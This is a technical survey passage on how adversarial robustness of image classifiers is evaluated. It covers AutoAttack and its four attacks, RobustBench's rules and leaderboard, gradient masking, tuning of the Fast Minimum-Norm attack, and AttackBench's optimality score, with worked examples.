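A curve or an area avoids the choice of a single perturbation budget, but any weakness in the underlying attack still affects the result. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) focuses on the attack and introduces AutoAttack, which tests a model at one ε in one norm and has no settings to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models.

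### The case for one ε

A claim of robustness is testable only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For example, anyone can refute a claim of 60% accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ by making the model misclassify more than 40% of the test images with perturbations no larger than that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore asks attackers to keep to the defence's stated threat model. An attack in another norm may reveal something useful, but it does not refute the claim.

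On a leaderboard, a shared ε also stops researchers from choosing the budget, or range of budgets, at which their own model looks best. With the area measure of Bouniot and colleagues, extending the range was enough to change the winner. A shared ε also lets a benchmark use all its computation on a strong attack at one budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) adds that a test should match the threat model used in training. It criticizes an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for ignoring this and for using excessively large perturbations. RobustBench's own perturbation limits are common in the literature and small enough that the correct label should not change.

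Weak attacks can also distort a ranking badly at the agreed ε. At 8/255, a CIFAR-10 defence called Adversarial Interpolation had a published accuracy 6 points higher than that of the network by Carmon and colleagues, but under AutoAttack its accuracy was 23 points lower than that network's. A curve drawn with the original attack would also have ranked the wrong network first at 8/255. But a test at one ε cannot show whether the two curves cross at other values of ε.

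### How gradients mislead an attack

Adversarial Interpolation shows signs of gradient masking, or useless gradients, which Sanyal and colleagues checked for. According to *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the term after black-box attacks broke defensive distillation, which had resisted white-box attacks.

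Large logits alone can make PGD fail. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the difference between the logits. If the correct logit leads by 2, 1 − p is about 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it increases the lead to 200 and reduces 1 − p to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD in ℓ∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work with a tiny gradient but not with one that is exactly zero.

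Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. Almost all its gradient values were zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger.

Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5. The numerator alone is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which changes with the scale of the logits. Across the models tested, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

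### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), which replaces PGD's fixed step size with a rule:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε.
2. At each checkpoint, count how many steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. If fewer than 75% did, halve the step size.
3. Also halve it if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous checkpoint.
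4. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and drops to 8/255 at the first checkpoint if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Large early steps explore the allowed region, and smaller ones then refine the best point. APGD also uses momentum, adding a quarter of the previous move to three-quarters of each new one.

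Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average accuracy was 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. With DLR loss, the averages were 48.5% and 50.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models with gradient masking, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

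The third attack is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm method related to DeepFool but designed to stay close to the original image. As *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* explains, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto a flat approximation of the decision boundary and takes a weighted average of the two. When it finds a misclassified image, it moves 10% of the way back to the original and searches again for a smaller perturbation. Rescaling the logits does not change the result.

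Like other minimum-norm attacks, FAB could supply a whole accuracy-perturbation curve, but AutoAttack uses only whether each distance is within ε.

The fourth attack, Square, is a black-box method that tries random changes and uses the model's output scores to decide which to keep. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed where gradient masking causes the other three to fail.

| Attack | Objective | Runs per image | Queries per image |
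|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raise the cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD-T | Reach a chosen wrong label, using DLR | 9 labels, 100 steps each | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | Find the nearest error for a chosen wrong label | 9 labels, 100 steps each | About 2,700 |
| Square | Lower the correct label's lead by random search | 1 run | 5,000 |

Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks did not break. Under the published settings, an image that survives all four attacks therefore takes about 9,700 queries, while one that APGD-CE breaks takes at most 200.

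### Retesting published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the exception, accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a PGD attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps. On nine randomised models, accuracy under AutoAttack was always lower than published, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

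Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not a fall from 64.25% to zero on one MNIST model. These results show how no single attack was reliable (accuracy in %):

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
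| Adversarial Interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

APGD-CE barely affects the Atzmon network, and FAB-T breaks none of the images that the k-Winners-Take-All network classifies correctly. That network keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its outputs jump as the input changes. As in the ten-image example, combining the attacks image by image can lower the accuracy further than any single attack does, by another 1.9 points for k-Winners-Take-All.

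*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends the same approach. Otherwise a study may conclude that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, although an attacker can use both attacks.

### Checks that expose a failing attack

An ensemble reduces the risk that every attack fails, but an evaluator still needs ways to notice failure. The same paper, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2019), recommends several checks:

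- An iterative attack should succeed more often than a single-step attack.
- A larger ε should increase the success rate.
- With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can turn the image into one of another class.
- Doubling the number of steps should leave the success rate about the same. If it rises, the attack had not finished. If it falls, something is wrong with the attack, because extra steps should not weaken it.
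- Gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, with very few exceptions among individual images.

Some results in the earlier sections fail these checks. PGD did worse than FGSM on the fully connected network in the PeerJ study, and the black-box NATTACK did better than BIM on ADP in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. Adversarial Interpolation also fails them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that PGD without a perturbation limit could not reduce its accuracy to zero, and that FGSM and AutoAttack gave very different accuracies.

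An attack can pass the checks and still be too weak. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) tested its own defence with PGD. Accuracy was 76.8% after one step and 44.8% after 40, and it fell to zero with no limit on the perturbation size. It also fell steadily as ε rose from 8/255 to 64/255. For images on which PGD had failed, sampling 100,000 random points around the image found no errors. AutoAttack still lowered accuracy to 39.4%, so PGD had overstated it by more than 5 points.

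*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its list of checks neither necessary nor sufficient, and warns that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough because researchers developed those settings against older defences. An evaluator should ask why a new defence might stop the usual attacks, then use the answer to design an attack for that defence, called an adaptive attack.

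AutoAttack always uses the same settings, which seems to go against this advice. Croce and Hein reply that even researchers who try to follow the guidelines can produce poor evaluations, and that the field lacked a reliable test that didn't need tuning for each defence. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which can be followed by adaptive attacks.

The two papers also use perturbation size differently. Carlini and colleagues want a full accuracy-perturbation curve as well as a stated threat model, mainly because several of the checks depend on the curve. For attacks without a perturbation limit, they recommend plotting success against distance, or reporting the mean or median distance if a single number is needed. Leaderboard maintainers can rank models at one ε and still ask for a curve as evidence that the attack worked.

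AutoAttack can be run at different perturbation sizes (ε), although the leaderboard requires everyone to use the same one. AutoAttack's fixed settings and image-by-image combination of attacks work equally well at each ε. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack at several values of ε on 1,024 validation images per model.

### RobustBench's rules

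RobustBench sets ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Its ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. It accepts only defences that meet three conditions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- The model always gives the same output for the same input.
- The model does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these conditions often obstruct standard attacks without becoming much more robust. Testing such defences properly usually takes an adaptive attack, and no standard procedure can produce one for every defence. The conditions make the ranking more reliable but exclude some defences that may be useful. The organisers plan to relax the conditions if reliable standard tests become available.

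New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the trained model, which the organisers test themselves. If the developers don't provide a copy but have run AutoAttack, the organisers may still list the model, but they mark the result as unverified.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an accepted model. The software therefore prints a warning if Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. For k-Winners-Take-All, Square lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Running Square 30 times instead of once then reduced accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

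The RobustBench organisers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found, and shows the AutoAttack result next to it.

### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but criticises it for lacking normally trained models for comparison. However, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard does include one such model, with 94.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

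In April 2026, a network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 ranking in ℓ∞ with 73.71% accuracy, compared with a best of 65.87% in late 2020. On CIFAR-100, a network by Zekai Wang and colleagues led with 42.66%. The newest entries in both rankings dated from 2024, so the rankings may omit more recent defences.

Neither leader would have been first under AutoAttack alone. In both cases, the highest AutoAttack accuracy belonged to a version of the leading network with an added component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. An adaptive attack replaced the gradient of this component with a simpler approximation and lowered the accuracy considerably. The leaderboards contain four modified networks that show the same pattern (accuracy in %):

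| Modification and original network | Original | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, Bartoldson (CIFAR-10) | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, Peng (CIFAR-10) | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, Wang (CIFAR-100) | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Stable neural ODE, Rebuffi (CIFAR-10) | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Every row shows an improvement under AutoAttack but a loss under the stronger evaluation. For the last network, attackers built perturbations on the original and transferred them to the modified version. The leaderboard marked that network's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable but did not mark the MeanSparse results, so the warning based on Square misses some failures.

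AutoAttack does much better on ordinary adversarially trained networks. When another evaluation found a lower accuracy for one of these networks, it was lower by at most 0.13 points. However, most entries have the same accuracy in both columns, which may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

### Cheaper attacks

APGD-T takes a lot of compute because it runs a separate attack for each of nine wrong labels. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), tried to get similar results from a single run. Their simplest version uses cross-entropy for the first gradient and DLR for the rest of the attack. A second version, A+, adds a few early steps that push the image away from an unlikely label, the one with the tenth-highest score.

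They tested both versions on robust networks for several datasets. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with DLR, untargeted | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Simplest version | 67.67% | 276 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| APGD-T | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

A+ came within 0.15 points of APGD-T in about a seventh of the time. The largest gap in the study was 0.70 points, on a network for house numbers. With five restarts for the untargeted attacks, A+ saved less time. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 6,340 seconds, compared with 11,163 for APGD-T.

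Running A+ together with APGD-T only lowered the accuracy on the first network from 67.29% to 67.25%, so the gain is mostly in speed. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted APGD-DLR in the ensemble, but standard AutoAttack already uses the targeted version. Replacing the targeted version would save more time but give a slightly looser upper bound.

*Adversarial Frontiers* instead builds ensembles of minimum-norm attacks and evaluates them over whole curves. Faster fixed-budget attacks also make curves quicker to compute, since seven runs of A+ at different values of ε would take about as long as one run of APGD-T at a single ε.

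## Tuning an attack before comparing it: the HO-FMN study

AutoAttack uses the same settings on every model. The alternative is to search for good settings on each model before running the attack. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN). The search made FMN stronger but took far more computation than the attack itself.

### How FMN adjusts the radius

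FMN works like PGD with a budget, ε, that changes at every step. Pintor and colleagues based it on the difference between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit, which is negative when the model misclassifies the image. At each step, the attack first sets ε:

- If it has not found an error yet, it sets ε to the current perturbation's size plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the decision boundary. The estimate treats the logit difference as linear and uses the distance formula for linear classifiers.
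- If it has found an error before but the model now classifies the image correctly, it enlarges ε by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the model misclassifies the image, it saves the perturbation if it is the smallest so far and shrinks ε by a factor of 1 − γ. It never lets ε exceed the smallest saved perturbation.

The attack then moves the perturbation in the direction that lowers the logit difference, projects it back to within ε and clips the pixel values to their valid range.

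Suppose ε is 0.040 and γ is 0.05. After a success, ε shrinks to 0.038. If the model classifies the image correctly at the next step, ε grows to 0.0399, and the attack continues to search for an error near the boundary. Over the run, γ falls to 0.0001, so ε changes less and less. The step size of the perturbation also falls.

FMN often needs few steps. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network in ℓ∞, it took 22 queries to come within 10% of the median distance it reached after 1,000. Each trial can therefore be short, which makes FMN convenient to tune.

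### Twelve versions of one attack

The original FMN has a fixed loss, a fixed rule for updating the perturbation (the optimiser) and a fixed schedule for reducing the step size. Mura and colleagues made all three interchangeable:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Logit difference, cross-entropy, DLR |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, Adam, AdaMax (a variant of Adam) |
| Step-size schedule, for gradient descent only | Cosine (a smooth decline) or plateau (a cut when the loss stops improving) |

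Adam and AdaMax adjust their own step sizes, so there are four combinations of optimiser and schedule. With three losses, that makes 12 configurations. Each also has numerical settings, such as the learning rate (the initial step size) and the momentum.

Mura and colleagues also changed the algorithm itself. Their version starts with an infinite ε instead of estimating the distance to the boundary, because with other losses the estimate could require an extra gradient computation. In ℓ∞, it uses only the gradient's sign.

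For each configuration and model, they looked for the settings with the smallest median distance, using Bayesian optimisation:

1. Run the attack with eight settings spread across the allowed ranges.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the median distance for untried settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Run the attack with the setting that promises the largest improvement, taking the uncertainty into account.
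4. Update the statistical model and repeat until there have been 32 trials.

The study covered 12 robust models from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, all in ℓ∞. Mura and colleagues tuned the attack on 4,096 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. For each model, they ranked the 12 tuned configurations by median distance and tested the top three on 1,000 separate images from the same dataset.

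### How much tuning helped

They compared the tuned attack with default FMN and with two versions of APGD, the fixed-budget attack in AutoAttack, using either cross-entropy or DLR loss. The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 were (accuracy in %):

| Model | Default FMN | Tuned FMN, ranked first in tuning | Tuned FMN, best of top three on test images | APGD, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
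| 1 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| 7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| 8 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| 9 | 63.5 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 61.0 |
| Average | 68.1 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |

Default FMN is weaker than APGD on all nine models. The configuration that ranked first in tuning lowers accuracy by another 1.9 to 3.9 points, which puts FMN roughly level with APGD. Tuned FMN beats APGD on four models, ties on one and loses on four. Some of these results depend on a single image, which accounts for 0.1 points of accuracy.

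Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat APGD on all but two of the nine models, but this is true only if one picks the best of the top three HO-FMN configurations after seeing the test results. They declined to compare HO-FMN with all of AutoAttack because that would mean comparing one attack with four, but they counted wins by comparing the best of three HO-FMN configurations with the better of two APGD versions.

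The ImageNet results are easier to interpret because the paper reports only the first-ranked configuration. At ε = 4/255, that configuration beat the better APGD version by 0.5 to 1.1 points and default FMN by 1.9 to 2.6 points across all three models.

The first-ranked configuration was not always the strongest on CIFAR-10, possibly in part because the search and the test measured different parts of the curve. The search minimised the median distance, which was between 11/255 and 13/255 for the first-ranked configurations, while the test measured accuracy at 8/255. The configuration with the smallest median distance is not necessarily the strongest at a smaller budget.

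### Which choices mattered

In an earlier version of the study, *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023), the choice of loss made the largest difference. That version used 100 tuning images and nine CIFAR-10 models. At 8/255, the average accuracy across combinations of optimiser and schedule ranged from 64% to 68% with the logit difference and from 83% to 96% with cross-entropy. Adam with the plateau schedule gave 64% with the logit difference and 96% with cross-entropy, so a poor choice of loss could make the same models look almost fully robust.

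The gap was much smaller in some of the 2025 results. On one CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy came second, with a median distance 0.4% larger than DLR's. The two studies differ in the algorithm, the search method and the number of tuning images, so it is unclear what helped cross-entropy.

The best configuration varied between models. Gradient descent with the cosine schedule and DLR loss ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, Adam with DLR on two, and gradient descent with the plateau schedule and DLR on one. Mura and colleagues describe DLR as consistently better, but the logit difference ranked first on two of the three ImageNet models. The rankings were often close, and on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models the top two configurations differed by less than 0.5% in median distance.

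The numerical settings varied more. For gradient descent with the cosine schedule and DLR loss, the best learning rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Several of the best configurations had a learning rate of 8/255, the lowest value allowed, so smaller values might have worked better. On one ImageNet model, the learning rate, momentum and dampening (which reduces the weight of each new gradient) were all at the top of their allowed ranges. Tuned results therefore still depend on the ranges the researchers chose.

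### Default settings, equal trials or equal total cost

Cinà and colleagues complain that papers introducing new attacks compare them with older ones under different settings and numbers of queries. Researchers can treat the settings more equally in at least three ways, each of which tests something different.

| Rule | What it measures | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack at its default settings | What a user gets without tuning | Authors who chose good defaults |
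| Every attack tuned with the same number of trials | How strong each attack becomes after a given search | Attacks that respond well to tuning, or have few settings to search |
| Tuning counted in the query budget | How strong an attack is for its total cost | Attacks that need little tuning, especially on small test sets |

AttackBench ranks attacks with their default settings under an equal query limit. This suits users who will run an attack without tuning it. But good defaults usually come from earlier tuning, which nobody counts, and the defaults may suit older models better than new ones.

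The default can also be unclear. Mura and colleagues' default FMN had an initial step size of 1. For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues had tried only initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000, because FMN's original scaling of the gradient makes each step small in ℓ∞. If the default version kept that scaling, some of the gain from tuning may have come from an unsuitable default step size.

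Pintor and colleagues came close to giving both attacks equal tuning trials when they compared FMN with PGD on ImageNet. They tuned both attacks on 20 images, trying four step sizes for FMN and six for PGD, then gave each 1,000 queries on 1,000 other images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images against one network and PGD on 51.0%. Against another network, both succeeded on 49.0%. PGD had more trials, so extra tuning cannot explain FMN's lead on the first network.

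The HO-FMN comparison was much less equal. The study ran 32 trials for each of 12 FMN configurations, or 384 per model, but it ran two versions of APGD without tuning either. APGD adjusts its own step size, but a search could still vary its fixed settings, such as the initial step size and momentum weight. The result shows that tuned FMN can match untuned APGD, but not which attack would be stronger if both were tuned.

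Giving each attack the same number of trials can still be unfair. Thirty-two trials cover one hyperparameter thoroughly but leave large gaps when there are six. A trial of one attack may also take ten times as much computation as a trial of another.

**Tuning counted in the budget.** If an attack uses q queries per image, and tuning takes T trials on m images each, the average cost for each of n test images is

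q + T · m · q / n

Each HO-FMN trial ran 200 steps on 128 images. At two queries per step, q is 400. For a test set of 1,000 images, tuning one configuration then adds about 1,640 queries per image, and tuning all 12 adds about 19,700, roughly twice as many as AutoAttack uses on an image that survives all four of its attacks. With 10,000 test images, tuning all 12 adds about 2,000 queries per image.

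Including tuning time also changes the comparison of running times. Mura and colleagues built the APGD curve with a five-step binary search for each image. On a batch of 128 images, this took about 20 seconds with DLR, while HO-FMN took about 5 seconds, excluding tuning. Tuning took 263 seconds per configuration. HO-FMN saves about 15 seconds per batch, so it needs about 18 batches, or 2,300 images, to make up for tuning one configuration. Tuning all 12 configurations would raise that to about 27,000 images, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

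The median distances in this test were 0.053 for HO-FMN and 0.054 for APGD. A five-step search between 0 and 32/255 can locate each distance only to within 1/255, or about 0.004, so the difference is too small to show which attack was stronger.

A researcher who evaluates one model once should count all the computation used for tuning. If the same settings work on many models, that computation can be divided among them. Mura and colleagues repeat the search for each new model, so their tuning computation can't be shared this way.

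### Choosing the best settings after the test

Trying every configuration on the test images and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image is a legitimate way to bound a model's robustness, because an adversarial example is valid no matter how many settings the attacker tried first. *Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks this way because different configurations of the same attack may find different perturbations for the same image.

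The same selection misleads when ranking attacks by their typical performance. Someone with a new model does not know in advance which settings will work best on each image, so they have to do all the runs. Pintor and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two median distances for each attack. The first used the best result for each image from 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points, and the second used the best single configuration for the whole dataset.

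| Model and norm | Attack | Best settings for each image | Same settings for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ℓ0 | BB | 8 | 152 |
| | FMN | 9 | 33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | BB | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| | FAB | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| | FMN | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Undefended network, MNIST, ℓ2 | DDN | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| | FMN | 1.41 | 1.61 |

BB, the Brendel and Bethge attack, starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. DDN is an earlier ℓ2 attack that also adjusts its radius as it runs. On the MNIST network in ℓ0, BB is slightly better than FMN when each image gets its best settings, but changes more than four times as many pixels when all images share the same settings. BB and FAB also swap ranks on CIFAR-10. On the undefended network, FMN loses its lead.

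The results with the best settings for each image are useful as bounds, but their reported query count is too low. Pintor and colleagues report them at 1,000 queries, which is the length of a single run. FMN was run with 12 combinations of settings and starting points, so it actually used about 12,000 forward passes per image.

Choosing after the test also rewards luck. Suppose two attacks are equally strong and the accuracy measured in each run varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If one attack gets a single run and the other keeps the best of three, the second will look about 0.4 points stronger on average, or about 0.9 points stronger if it keeps the best of 16.

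To avoid this when ranking attacks, researchers can choose the configuration on separate images and report its test result even if another configuration does better. For HO-FMN, the configuration that ranked first in tuning has four wins, one tie and four losses against APGD on CIFAR-10.

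## AttackBench: ranking attacks under an equal query limit

AttackBench (Cinà et al., AAAI 2025) compares attacks more evenly than the HO-FMN study, which gave one attack 384 tuning trials and its rival none. It mostly leaves attacks at their default settings, gives each the same maximum number of passes through the model, and scores the whole accuracy-perturbation curve. This puts FGSM, DeepFool and their successors on one scale, although the scores also depend heavily on which software library an attack comes from.

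### What the benchmark covers

AttackBench covers 20 gradient-based attacks, with code from six public libraries and, where available, the original implementations. It reports 102 implementations, but this total includes the same code once for each norm: 6 in ℓ0, 21 in ℓ1, 42 in ℓ2 and 33 in ℓ∞. For example, the original FMN code works in all four norms, so it counts as four implementations.

AttackBench tested the attacks on nine models. The five for CIFAR-10 are an undefended network, one trained for provable robustness, two adversarially trained networks, and the k-Winners-Take-All network whose gradients misled some of the attacks in AutoAttack. The four for ImageNet are an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

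Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but the ones they describe add up to only 650. They ran 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models, which makes 510 experiments. For ImageNet, they dropped some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 and ran the remaining 35 on four models, which makes 140. They do not explain the other 165 in the published text.

### The cap and the search over ε

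Each attack may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps if each step takes one pass of each kind. AttackBench wraps the model in software that counts the passes. Cinà and colleagues explain in the extended version of the paper that, once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero. The attack's code can then keep running without crashing, but it gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some libraries return the last perturbation they tried even if an earlier one was better.

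For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest successful ε on each image. In ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one value that fails and one that works, it runs a binary search between them. The extended version gives ten as the usual number of trials. For example, if an attack needs 5.1/255 on an image, it fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. The six remaining trials then locate the threshold to within a sixteenth of 1/255.

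The search divides the attack's passes among its trials, so with ten trials BIM gets about 100 steps at each ε instead of 1,000 steps at a single ε. Cinà and colleagues therefore set the number of steps to fit the cap, an exception to their rule of using default settings. They also shortened most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose default is 10,000 steps for each of several values of the penalty constant.

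### The optimality score

The score compares each attack with the best result of the whole pool. For every image, take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. The curve of these distances is the attack frontier. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the frontier's accuracy is zero, and let ρ be the model's accuracy on clean images. The optimality score of attack a on one model is

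score(a) = (ρ · ε₀ − area under a's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

with both areas running from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ · ε₀ is the area of a box, and it equals the area under the curve of an attack that breaks nothing within ε₀. The numerator is the part of the box that the attack removes, and the denominator is the part that the whole pool removes. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that breaks nothing scores 0.

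For attacks A and B on the ten images from the section on accuracy-perturbation curves, the frontier is:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller distance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The mean of these distances is 3.5, which is the area under the frontier. Accuracy reaches zero at ε₀ = 9. The model classifies nine of the ten clean images correctly, so the box has an area of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

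A's curve has an area of 4.0 up to ε = 9. Its full area is 4.1, but its distance of 10 on the last image now counts as 9. For the same reason, B's area is 4.4 instead of 4.7. The scores are

A: (8.1 − 4.0) / (8.1 − 3.5) = 4.1 / 4.6 = 0.89

B: (8.1 − 4.4) / (8.1 − 3.5) = 3.7 / 4.6 = 0.80

Because an area under the curve is a mean distance, the numerator also has a simpler form:

ρ · ε₀ − area = (1/n) · Σ max(ε₀ − dᵢ, 0), summed over the images that the model originally classified correctly

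An attack gets credit on each image for how far its perturbation size falls below ε₀. A gets 8 on image 2, 7 on image 3 and so on, for a total of 41. B's total is 37 and the frontier's is 46. Image 1 adds nothing to any total, which is why the box uses clean accuracy.

The formula in the published paper has ρ(ε₀), the accuracy at the far end of the range, where the extended version has ρ, the clean accuracy. The surrounding text makes clear that clean accuracy is correct. On the frontier, accuracy at ε₀ is zero by definition. With zero in place of ρ, A would score 4.0/3.5 = 1.14 and B would score 1.26. Both scores would exceed the maximum of 1, and the weaker attack would rank first.

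The hardest image for the pool sets ε₀, so one image can change the scale of all the scores. Suppose we add an eleventh image on which both attacks need a distance of 30. The box becomes much wider, and the scores rise to 0.97 for A and 0.95 for B, although both attacks perform as before on the other ten images. A small gap between high scores can therefore hide a substantial difference in perturbation size.

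Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by global optimality, which is an attack's average score over the models for each dataset, expressed as a percentage.

### A new attack can reorder the old ones

The frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose attack C joins A and B, and needs a distance of 5 on each of the nine images that the model classifies correctly. C is far worse than the others on the easy images but better on the three hardest. The frontier now ends at ε₀ = 5, and the credits are 13 for A, 15 for B and 18 for the frontier. A's score falls to 0.72 and B's rises to 0.83, so they swap ranks even though their own results haven't changed. C scores 0, even though it supplied the frontier's distances on the three hardest images.

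The area measure of Bouniot and colleagues had a similar weakness, because a different range could change which attack won. In AttackBench, the pool of attacks determines the range. With around a hundred implementations in the pool, adding one more will usually change the frontier very little, but ε₀ could change more because it depends on a single image.

When a new attack is added, AttackBench can recompute the scores without rerunning the older attacks, because it stores each attack's distance on every image under a fingerprint of that image. A published score is still meaningful only together with the pool of attacks used to compute it.

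The frontier can also overestimate the true minimum distance, because it is built only from the best results of the attacks tested. If all of these attacks fail in the same way, they can all get high scores. This is most likely on the k-Winners-Take-All network, because AttackBench includes no gradient-free attacks and the gradient-free Square was AutoAttack's strongest attack on that network. APGD's score of 93.2 there means only that it came close to the best gradient-based result.

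### FGSM, DeepFool and the iterative attacks

These are some of the average scores on the five CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞:

| Attack | Implementation | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Inventors' code | 97.5 | 775 | 755 |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6 | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2 | 1,000 | 990 |
| FGSM | Five libraries with similar results | 62.9 | 40 | 20 |
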